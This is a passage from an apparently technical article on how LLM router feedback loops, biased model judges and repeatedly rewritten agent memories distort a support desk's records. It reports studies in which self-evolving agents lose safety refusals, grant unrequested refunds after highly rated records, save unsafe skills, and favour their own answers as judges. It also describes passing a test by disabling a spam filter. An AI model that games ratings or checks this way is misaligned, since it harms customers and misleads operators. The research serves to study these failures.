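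| Training the router directly on the doubly robust estimates | 84.97 | 65.51 | 56.95 |

The last row is Tsiourvas and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the router's choices directly to minimise the estimated regret, rather than predicting each model's score and picking the highest. When only accuracy mattered, this method, using only a log, came within about one point of a router that had seen all 13 results for each question.

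However, most of the improvement over the second row has little to do with propensities. At $\lambda=0$, fitting a separate outcome predictor for each model gained 16.5 of the 18.1 points, switching to doubly robust estimates added 0.2, and training the router directly on those estimates added 1.4.

The simulation also generated its artificial log in an unusual way. For each question, it picked a model with probability proportional to $e^{a}$, where $a$ is that model's accuracy on that question. If answers are simply right or wrong, a model that would answer correctly is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that wouldn't. Every model therefore keeps a propensity of at least 3%, far more than a greedy router would give a neglected agent, which made the simulation easier than a real desk. But it was also harder, because the picks depended on which answers would be right, information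 a live router doesn't have beforehand. This distorts the log so badly that a model with a true accuracy of 60% would appear to have one of nearly 80%. The simulation had no feedback loop, because the router never used what it had learned to collect new records.

### Keeping a random slice outside the loop

The desk can also check the profiles directly, without any weighting, by routing a slice of traffic at random. If it routes 5% of 10,000 missing-mail messages this way, each of the four agents gets about 125. Email's success rate would come out near 90% and Domains' near 70%, with standard errors of 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points. If Email's profile doesn't mention missing mail, the desk has found a fault that it would never have found in its ordinary records. While Domains is still the favourite, random routing loses about 12 successes per 1,000 missing-mail messages, because a randomly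 chosen agent solves only 45% on average, compared with Domains' 70%.

The desk has to keep the results from the random traffic out of the success stores and not use them to rewrite descriptions. Otherwise it would be checking the profiles against evidence used to write them. A desk that also needs these results for learning could split the random traffic at random, using half for learning and half for checking.

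An engineer can also use the slice to test a new router before it handles live customer messages. The engineer runs the new router on the 500 messages and keeps those where it picks the same agent as the random draw, about 125 of them. The results on those messages are a fair sample of how the new router would have performed on all 500.

In Schnabel and colleagues' test on music ratings from Yahoo, a small random sample was enough to cut the squared error by nearly half. The training data held more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves. Another 54,000 ratings were for songs drawn at random. The researchers used 5% of those, about 2,700, to estimate propensities and kept the rest for testing. Weighting reduced the error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller set of coat ratings, for which they had estimated propensities without a random sample, the error fell only from 1.20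 to 1.09.

### Measuring concentration

An operator can compute how concentrated the work is without any random traffic. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the tasks, the entropy of the shares is

$$H=-\sum_i s_i\log_2 s_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one agent does everything and 2 when four agents have equal shares. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to interpret because it can be read as an effective number of agents. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6 agents, and shares of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2% give about 1.3. A steady fall over several months is a reason to look more closely, preferably at one kind of task at a time, since a healthy division of labour also gives each kind of task to a few agents.

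*RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different measure. It calculates the entropy of the router's probabilities for each question separately, then averages the results. A router that confidently sent half of its questions to each of two models would score 0, although it divided the work equally. The measure is therefore better at detecting overconfidence than concentration.

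Neither measure distinguishes a good concentration from a bad one. If Domains gets 90% of the missing mail and Email gets 10%, the entropy is 0.47, and it stays at 0.47 if the two agents swap shares.

### Concentration without a feedback loop

Routers can also concentrate their choices without a feedback loop. On one test with three candidate models, a router in RouterEval had an average entropy of 0.29, compared with 1.59 for random choice. It had learned from a fixed set of results, and Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another router with an entropy of 1.43 was equally accurate.

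In the extreme form, which researchers call routing collapse, a router sends nearly everything to one model. A 2026 paper by Lai, Chen and Ye, first titled *When Routing Collapses*, examines routers that choose the most expensive model whenever the budget allows, even when a cheaper one would do equally well. In the first version, they attributed this to the training objective. Many routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the decision depends only on which score is higher, so a small error can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

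The November 2026 revision, *When LLM Routers Overpay*, changes that diagnosis. Random errors should favour the cheaper model as often as the expensive one, and in a controlled test the expensive model did come out ahead about 50% of the time. Adding a small bonus for each model's general ability raised that share to between 68% and 79%, depending on the benchmark. Giving the same bonuses to the wrong models brought it back to about 50%.

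Trained routers seem to acquire such a bonus on their own. One router that predicts scores favoured the expensive model 97.6% of the time. When Lai and colleagues kept only each model's average score, the figure was 98.6%, and when they removed the averages, it dropped to 46.0%. A router that had learned rankings still favoured the expensive model 81.6% of the time, so learning rankings alone doesn't solve the problem.

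If a router that predicts scores can't tell from a question which model will do well, its safest prediction for each model is close to that model's average. It then sends nearly every question to the model with the best average. For the same reason, a support desk whose router can't tell one email problem from another would send them all to one agent, even with perfectly fair records.

Lai and colleagues' remedy, EquiRouter, compares models in pairs. If one model does clearly better on a question, training pushes its score above the other's. If they do about equally well, training pushes up the cheaper one. For a pair in which model $i$ should beat model $j$, the penalty is

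$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores, so the penalty shrinks as the right model pulls ahead. EquiRouter also predicts each model's results, as ordinary routers do.

On the RouterBench benchmark, EquiRouter matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of the cost of always using that model. The best of the other routers needed 98%, and Tsiourvas and colleagues' method needed 99.5%. Removing EquiRouter's preference for cheaper models barely changed the cost (89.3%), but when score prediction replaced the whole pairwise objective, the router never matched the strongest model. These results still give some support to the first version's emphasis on comparing models, although three other ranking methods also failed to match the strongest model.

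Other papers find other causes. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), routers collapsed onto the smallest model because it was the correct choice for 79.3% of the questions in one test. All three versions of the router, which used different features of the question, almost never picked another model and scored about 79.3%. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes the collapse to noise, since a model's success or failure on a single question is partly luck. Its remedy is to group similar questions and train the router on each model's success rate in the group.

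None of these routers learned from records produced by its own choices. An operator who sees one agent receiving most of the tasks therefore can't conclude from this alone that the feedback loop is responsible. Adding exploration would do little for a router that can't distinguish between tasks.

Krauth and colleagues separate the effect of feedback from other causes by training one copy of a recommender on ratings of its own recommendations and another on ratings of random items. They attribute the difference in performance to feedback. In one of their simulations, different users' recommendations were more alike when they came from the copy trained on random items, so feedback had reduced the uniformity that people often blame it for causing. A desk could make the same comparison by building a second set of profiles from its random slice. Both sets should use the same number of records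 to keep the comparison fair.

### Running the loop again

Repeating the process is the most direct test of whether early luck matters, and the Music Lab researchers did this with eight separate worlds. An engineer has all four agents answer the same 1,000 past messages once, which takes 4,000 runs. The loop can then go through the messages any number of times, looking up the stored answer of whichever agent the router picks. Each rerun still requires routing and rewriting, but no new answers.

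The reruns should differ in the order of the messages, the seed questions or the starting descriptions. The important result is how much the final shares vary between reruns. If a fixed router chose between two agents by tossing a coin, each agent's share after 1,000 messages would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. In the urn model with five seed questions per agent, it is about 15 points. Two reruns could agree by chance, but ten or twenty would easily reveal a difference of that size.

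Reruns that change only the order may miss a fault they all share. If Email's description never mentions missing mail, Email could lose in every rerun, and the matching results would look reassuring. The engineer should also start some runs with profiles that favour Email.

| Winner when Domains starts ahead | Winner when Email starts ahead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Email | The loop corrects a bad start |
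| Domains | Email | The starting profiles decide the outcome |
| Domains | Domains | Something other than the start favours Domains |

In the last case, better seed questions won't help. The router may have a fixed bias toward Domains, as Lai and colleagues' routers had toward expensive models, or the judge may be marking Domains' wrong answers as correct. Propensity weights can't correct the judge's errors.

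## When the quality gate is wrong

The system never observes whether an answer is right, only whether the quality gate accepted it. However fairly the router shares out the work, the loop therefore learns how often the gate accepts each agent's answers. For an agent with true success rate $\mu$, let $c$ be the share of its right answers that the gate accepts, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the gate accepts. The agent's acceptance rate is

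$$\mu c+(1-\mu)w .$$

Suppose agent A is right 80% of the time and agent B 70%. A's mistakes are easy to spot. B writes with the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, and the gate accepts half of its wrong answers.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 74% | 81.5% |
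| Entries stored after 1,000 tasks | 740 | 815 |
| Wrong answers among them | 20 | 150 |

B is the worse agent, but it has the higher acceptance rate and the larger store. More exploration makes the router more likely to choose B. If each agent tries 100 tasks, A will have the higher acceptance rate by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 tasks each, that happens about once in 40,000 times. A greedy router that got stuck on A after a lucky start would therefore serve customers better than one that explored thoroughly and settled on B. As work moved from A to B, the desk's recorded success rate would rise from 74% to 81.5%, while the share of problems it actually solved would fall from 80% to 70%. Checking a random sample of traffic wouldn't reveal the problem either if the same judge graded it.

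A gate that errs at the same rates with every agent does less damage. If it accepted 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from both agents, A would score 82% and B 78%. The order is still correct, but detecting the smaller gap takes more than five times as many trials. The order reverses only when the gate is more lenient with one agent than with another, and the difference doesn't have to be extreme. With the other figures in the table unchanged, B overtakes A once the gate accepts more than a quarter of B's wrong answers.

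### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

FlyRoute uses one model as router, judge and summariser, so a single misconception can affect every stage. Suppose the support desk does the same, and its model treats all missing mail after a domain move as a domain fault. It routes a customer whose mailbox is full to Domains, then judges an answer about domain settings acceptable because it would have given the same explanation. If this happens 20 times, the desk's judge might let nearly all 20 wrong answers into the store, while a judge without the misconception that accepts 10% of wrong answers would let in about two.

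Using a different model as judge helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar mistakes.

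Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct when it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. The underrating could hurt an agent with an unusual skill. If Email reads the domain records and finds a cause the judge wouldn't have thought of, the judge may mark a correct answer wrong. The desk's judge reads and assesses the answer, so it may make this mistake less often than a judge that only compares the answer with its own.

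*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also gives direct evidence on $w$, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. Twelve models wrote code for 177 problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the tests gave the true answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as a pass when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and two of the twelve judges were slightly harder on their own code than on other models'.

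GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so picking the judge with the best overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The bias probably arises because a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program overlooks it again while reading the program. The bias was much smaller on simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoids commas, and was statistically clear for only two judges.

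Newer models still favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the list of grading criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26, and showing the models which of them had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09.

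Hiding an agent's name from the judge, which FlyRoute's prompt doesn't always do, would therefore remove very little of this bias. The judges seem to respond to style or reasoning habits that they share with the writer. Other things being equal, they also ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher if it was twice as long. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' assessments, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which ranking of any particular answer was right.

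At the support desk, the effect would depend on which models the agents use. If all four agents and the judge run on the same model, the favouritism applies to every agent and mostly makes the gate too lenient. If Domains runs on the judge's model and Email runs on another company's, Domains gets an advantage unrelated to how well it solves problems. An agent could also gain this advantage suddenly if a model alias moved it onto the judge's model.

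### How stored errors spread

Stored wrong answers can also lead to more wrong answers. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents that look up similar past tasks before starting a new one. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies network attacks from traffic data. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

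Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four storage rules. The rules were to add no outputs, all outputs, those a language model accepted, or only those that passed a check against the known answer. The last rule stood in for careful human grading.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
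| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed the check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

In the driving test, the language model accepted 981 of 2,000 outputs and the strict check accepted 998, but they accepted different outputs, so the results differed by 14 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the agent did worse than if it had stored nothing. It succeeded on only about 741 tasks, so at least 240 of the 981 outputs it stored were failures.

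The hospital test had an even weaker gate, which accepted any run that the model marked as finished. It let in 1,781 outputs, but the agent got only about 750 answers right, so at least 58% of the additions were wrong. Yet accuracy rose from 17% with the original 100 examples to 31%. Using a bad gate can therefore be better than adding no records, and an operator who saw that improvement might not suspect that most of the store was wrong.

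Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. If that output was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If the gate also accepts the new output, the store holds two examples of the mistake for the agent to copy in later tasks.

To measure this spread, they reran the driving test under each rule with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. Under the rules that added everything or relied on the language model, the gap between the ordinary run and the corrected run kept growing. Under the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary run was slightly ahead. In a separate test, they added random errors to the starting examples, and performance fell sharply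 within 500 tasks even though the agent stored nothing new.

Deleting bad records later doesn't compensate for a weak judge, because the system uses the judge's grades to decide what to delete. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that had been used at least five times and had led to poor results. With strict grades, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model's grades, it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the system deleted useful examples.

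### Successes that did harm

A gate can also correctly pass a finished task and still record something the operator wouldn't want repeated. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean that an agent becomes less safe as it improves itself from experience. They had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save summaries of the strategies it used. With those summaries in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the proportion of requests in which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

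In another test, Shao and colleagues gave agents invented records of past cases with customer ratings, followed by a new case in which the best-rated action was the wrong one. A customer-service agent, for example, might see that refunds earned high ratings and offer one to a customer who hadn't asked. Leading models chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases when given such records, and never without them. In a longer simulation, an agent behaved well for about 50 conversations, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and soon began giving refunds freely.

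In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eleven newer models and 40 cases, ten in each of four fields. They also tried adding a warning to the prompt. The table averages their results over the eleven models.

| Harmful choices | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without past records | 48% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
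| With records of "successes" | 81% | 89% | 64% | 32% |
| With records and a warning | 54% | 80% | 55% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no harmful choices under any condition, so the effect isn't inevitable. The warning helped the other ten models in some fields and did little in others, and two models did worse in sales with it. The researchers put a tempting shortcut in these cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents would go wrong in ordinary work.

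Saved skills, which are written procedures that an agent reuses, can carry the same problem into later work. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of learning skills. The agents learned from 18 tasks, half of them deliberately malicious. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agents harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved some unsafe skills, and 15 did harm during the harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious learning tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of later harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

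Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more likely to complete malicious ones in 17. An operator who measured only completed work would often have seen an improvement. Screening skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut later harm from 21.3% to 4.0% on one agent, but also lowered its completion of harmless tasks from 53% to 41%. A version that also tested whether each repaired skill was still useful kept completion at 52%, with harm at 5.3%.

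These studies concern an agent's own memory and skills, so applying them to profiles is an inference. A profile that only the router reads wouldn't change how an agent behaves, but it would change how much work the agent gets. If Billing learned to win high grades with unnecessary refunds, its store would fill with refund cases, its description would present it as good at resolving complaints, and the router would send it more complaints. Wrong answers could spread in a similar way, because each one the gate accepts makes the agent look like a better match for similar questions, which gives it more chances to repeat the error.

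### Tests and separate judges

For some tasks, the desk can replace the judge's opinion with a test. For example, after Domains changes a customer's mail settings, a script can send a message and check that it arrives. In Pombal and colleagues' results, the twelve judges' accuracy at predicting test results on the coding problems ranged from 46% to 97%, which is a reason to run tests instead of asking a model to predict the outcome.

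A test covers only what its designer thought to check. For example, an agent can pass a test of whether a message arrives by switching off the customer's spam filter. Many tasks, such as explaining a bill, have no test at all. If the Domains agent is graded by a strict test and the Billing agent by a lenient judge, Billing's record will look better than it should, so the desk should compare agents only on tasks it grades the same way.

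Where no test exists, the desk can at least use separate models for routing and judging, preferably with a judge that none of the agents use. This removes the most direct way for a shared misconception to get through, though Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that the models will still have many mistakes in common. A further step is to use a panel of judges from several companies. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, the vote favoured each model's own work less than that model did alone, but some of the bias remained.

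Panels also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the most accurate recent judges shared more errors than their full panel of ten, even when they came from different companies. Adding a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and two specialised decision models tended to make the same mistakes.

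### Grading some rejected answers by hand

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. At the support desk, people who know the subject would grade a random sample of answers, which has to include answers that the gate rejected.

Suppose Email writes very short answers and the judge penalizes them. Email is right 90% of the time, but the gate accepts only 60% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 55%. Domains is right 70% of the time, and the gate accepts 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, for an overall rate of 69.5%. Someone who checked only accepted answers would find that 98% of Email's and 96% of Domains' were right, and would conclude that the gate was working well, even though 80% of Email's rejected answers were also right.

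If $a$ is the acceptance rate, $v$ the share of accepted answers that people judge right, and $u$ the share of rejected answers that they judge right, then the agent's true success rate is

$$\mu = a v+(1-a)u .$$

For agent B at the start of this section, this gives $0.815\times0.816+0.185\times0.189$, or 70%, as it should. If the acceptance rates are well established, 400 human grades are usually enough to show that A is better. Grading 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each agent gives standard errors of about 1.7 percentage points for A and 3.2 for B. The answers should come from randomly routed messages, so that neither agent gets harder ones.

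The desk must also keep its rejected answers, which a success store discards. The graders need a way to check the facts, such as access to the customer's account, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool people too. The 400 grades cover one kind of task and one pair of agents. A desk with 20 kinds of task would need 8,000 grades to compare a pair on all of them, and would have to repeat the grading whenever an agent or the judge changed.

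### Meta-Router: correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

A system can save on human grading by learning when the cheap judge tends to be wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, do this for a choice between an expensive model and a cheap one. For a question $q$, let $m(q)$ be the average advantage of the expensive model according to trusted graders, and $\eta(q)$ its average advantage according to the cheap judge. The judge's bias on that question is

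$$\Delta(q)=m(q)-\eta(q) .$$

The method estimates $\Delta$ from a small set of trusted labels and a large set of cheap ones, adds the estimate to each cheap label, and trains the router on both sets together. The same idea would work for choosing between Email and Domains. Suppose positive labels favour Email, and on messages about missing mail the judge's labels average −0.2 while the trusted graders' labels average +0.2. The method would then add 0.4 to each of the judge's labels on those messages. It would add nothing on password questions, where the judge and the graders agree.

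The trusted and cheap labels usually belong to different questions, so the method can't just subtract one from the other. In the version that worked best, it first predicts each label $o_i$ from the question alone, ignoring who graded it. Call this prediction $\hat\gamma(q_i)$. It also predicts the probability $\hat p(q_i)$ that a question like this one has a trusted label. With $t_i$ equal to 1 for a trusted label and 0 for a cheap one, it then looks for the function $\Delta$ that minimises

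$$\sum_i\Bigl[\bigl(o_i-\hat\gamma(q_i)\bigr)-\bigl(t_i-\hat p(q_i)\bigr)\Delta(q_i)\Bigr]^2 .$$

If trusted labels tend to be higher than cheap ones on similar questions, the best-fitting $\Delta$ is positive there.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The routers chose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. With 100, 500 or 1,000 trusted labels, routers trained on corrected labels generally chose better than those trained on the trusted labels alone, and the advantage was largest when trusted labels were scarce. Mixing trusted labels with uncorrected cheap ones did poorly even with 1,000 trusted labels, because the cheap ones outnumbered them.

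The "trusted" labels in this test came from GPT-5-mini applying the doctors' criteria, and the other labels came from the same model without the criteria. The experiment shows that the method can recover what the criteria add, but it could not detect mistakes that GPT-5-mini made both with and without them. The correction also works only for kinds of question that appear in both sets. If people grade only password questions, the system gets no information about how the judge grades questions about missing mail.

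Each label also compares two models' answers to the same question, but a routed message normally gets only one answer. To use the method as published, a desk would have to run both agents on some messages. It would also need new trusted labels after a change to either agent, since a correction based on Email's old, terse answers could overrate Email once an update made its answers longer.

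## Drift when descriptions are rewritten again and again

An agent's description can become inaccurate even if the quality gate lets through only sound examples. The model that rewrites the description has to decide which successes belong together, which details matter and what to cut to stay within the length limit. A few days later it does this again, starting from its own earlier text. Small mistakes can add up over these rewrites until the description no longer fits the agent.

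### One description over three rewrites

Suppose an engineer updates the Email agent's description to mention its new tool, which can read the records of any domain the company hosts. The system then rewrites the description three times, each time using 20 new, correctly graded successes.

| Version | Description | New successes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's text | "Mailboxes, passwords and spam filters. Fixes missing mail after a domain move, if we host the domain." | – |
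| First rewrite | "Mailboxes, passwords and spam filters. Fixes missing mail, if we host the domain." | Some mail lost after domain moves, some lost because of full mailboxes |
| Second rewrite | "Mailboxes, passwords and spam filters. Fixes missing mail." | A similar mixture |
| Third rewrite | "Fixes missing mail for schools and other large organisations." | 18 messages from staff at one school, two password resets |

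The first rewrite merges cases that need different repairs. Customers describe both a domain move and a full mailbox as missing mail, so the model puts them under one heading. That heading also covers faults that Email can't fix, such as mail stopping when the company suspends an account over an unpaid bill.

The second rewrite drops the condition that email works only when no other company hosts the domain. The success store leaves out failures, so every example the model reads meets this condition, which makes it look safe to cut.

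The third rewrite is based on a narrow run of tasks, because one school changed its domain that week and all its staff wrote in about it. The new description presents domain changes as the agent's specialism and no longer mentions passwords or spam filters.

Each new version also depends on the wording of the previous one. The third version still includes the unconditional claim that the agent can fix missing mail, because the model started from the second version and none of the new successes contradicted it. FlyRoute prompts the model to keep old wording unless new evidence conflicts with it. This prevents needless changes, but it also preserves early mistakes, since a successful answer rarely contradicts a claim that is too broad.

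### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its lessons

The best evidence on repeated rewriting comes from lessons that agents write for their own later use, so it applies to router profiles only by analogy.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles modelled on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from puzzles and their correct solutions, so grading errors could not have corrupted the lessons. It then revised the lessons as it went through the same puzzles again.

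| 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of lessons | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least half the time without memory. That choice guarantees the 33 in the first row and may make the 58.5% slightly too high. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't have this problem and is far larger than the variation between runs.

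The average also doesn't show a change after the first round. The lessons had made some puzzles easier, but they left the model unable to solve 11 that it could solve before. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time.

Updating step by step did more damage than summarising everything at once. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, lessons written in one pass over all the material gave an average accuracy of 70.0% over ten runs, while lessons that GPT-5.4 revised after each puzzle gave 55.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of these puzzles that the model failed, but the tables show that it solved roughly that share.)

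Zhang and colleagues also varied what the model could see and change during an update. They tested the resulting lessons on 50 new puzzles after 400 updates:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but edited none | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
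| Kept the solved puzzles and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%. The researchers call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but forbidding it alone raised accuracy by only seven points. Hiding the old lessons as well added another 20, which suggests that anchoring did much of the harm. But the three middle figures have no error margins, and with 50 puzzles a single score has a standard error of about seven points. Hiding the old lessons lowered accuracy when the model processed eight puzzles per update instead of one. With fewer updates, early mistakes had less chance to build up, and with the lessons hidden, the model could not see where new material belonged.

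One lesson was about puzzles in which a frame encloses some of the shapes. It began with instructions to mirror the shapes inside, but a later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last version replaced recolouring with shifting. The part about finding the frame stayed almost word for word the same. In another run, GPT-5-mini started with a lesson about recolouring the largest object and rewrote it 50 times. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to the maximum of some "derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying what to measure.

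Merging could be just as harmful. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which covered six types of rule, one memory contained a single lesson, about frames. GPT-5.4 was then given a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. It passed all ten tests without the memory and none with it.

### Stronger models and unusual details

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better models manage their notes more carefully. They gave four models full control of their memory through OpenCode, a coding agent, so each model could inspect, revise and delete anything in it.

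| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined. Some decline is expected, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped by only five or six puzzles out of 50, and Sonnet still did better than it had without memory. The other two models lost 11 puzzles each, which is harder to attribute to luck.

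Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt to roughly 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the prompt it found instructed the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert instructions for various jobs 30 times, without new evidence or any test of the results. When agents built on the same models used the rewritten instructions, their average pass rate on SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, fell from 40.2% to 25.7%. About half of that loss came with the first rewrite.

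To find out which of the expert's points were lost, the researchers also had each model write ten sets of instructions from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version, and checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. The models were much more likely to keep points they would have written anyway than points only the expert had supplied. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the points that appeared in all ten sets had survived, compared with 23.1% of the points that appeared in none.

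Restoring the unusual points that had been lost raised the pass rate to 34.5%, compared with 30.1% for restoring the other lost points. Newer models also lost unusual points. On SkillsBench, GPT-6.1-Sol kept 7% of them, less than the 37% kept by Anthropic's lightweight Claude Haiku 5.5.

This pattern would be especially bad for a profile. A model asked to describe an email support agent would mention mailboxes, passwords and spam without being given those details. It probably wouldn't mention that the agent can read domain records, which is the fact the router most needs. Unlike in this experiment, new successes could restore that fact, but only if the router kept sending the Email agent messages that call for reading domain records.

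### How an error can outlive the rule that caused it

A bad lesson may return after it is deleted if the records it shaped remain. Suppose the Email agent has a rule to always reset the customer's password when mail is missing. The reset is pointless, but the agent does it, then finds and fixes the real fault, and the gate correctly passes the answer. An engineer deletes the rule, but a model later searches these successes for patterns, finds that they all begin with a password reset, and writes the rule again.

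Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They split it into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the records behind a new lesson include work that an agent did with a faulty lesson in its prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a lesson based on such records is faulty too, and $\eta$ the chance that the system then stores it. The chance that a new lesson continues the error in this way is

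$$q\,\alpha\,\eta .$$

With values of 60%, 50% and 80%, it is 24%. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the old records, so $q$ stays high until new records replace them or the system stops using them. Better summarising would lower $\alpha$, and a stricter check before storage would lower $\eta$.

A profile could reproduce errors in a similar way. If a rewrite wrongly describes Billing as an expert in bank chargebacks, the router sends it chargeback questions, and any wrong answers that the judge passes are stored as "successes" that support the claim. Deleting the claim from the profile would not remove those answers.

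The evidence that this happens is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues recorded which stored lessons were in an agent's prompt during each task, which showed which earlier lessons could have influenced each new one. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if at least one of the earlier lessons that could have influenced them was also flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

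However, a lesson that agents retrieve mainly for hard tasks will look harmful even if it helps, and agents may retrieve lessons derived from it for the same tasks. The flags are also crude, because a lesson could be judged after only three retrievals. If a harmless lesson is retrieved for three tasks that an agent has an even chance of solving, it has a 50% chance of being flagged. The paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group, and the researchers had not checked the totals against the detailed logs. They describe the association as consistent with error reproduction and do not claim that one faulty lesson caused the next.

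### Keeping the records and writing fresh guidance

The simplest precaution is to keep the original records, so that the evidence is still there if a summary is bad. An agent can also read the records directly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with all the records in its prompt and 52% with no memory. Three methods that turned the records into lessons scored 75%, 69% and 57%. Lessons sometimes did better than records on other tests. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one method's lessons and at most 70% with records.

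Records take up much more space, though. In the puzzle experiments, 400 solved examples filled about 250,000 tokens. Even FlyRoute's 20 past questions per agent, cut to 450 characters each, can come to 36,000 characters for four agents, compared with 2,000 for four learned descriptions at their maximum length. The descriptions added little once the router had those examples, but Li and colleagues did not test learned descriptions without examples, so their results don't show what would be lost if a desk kept only the descriptions to save space.

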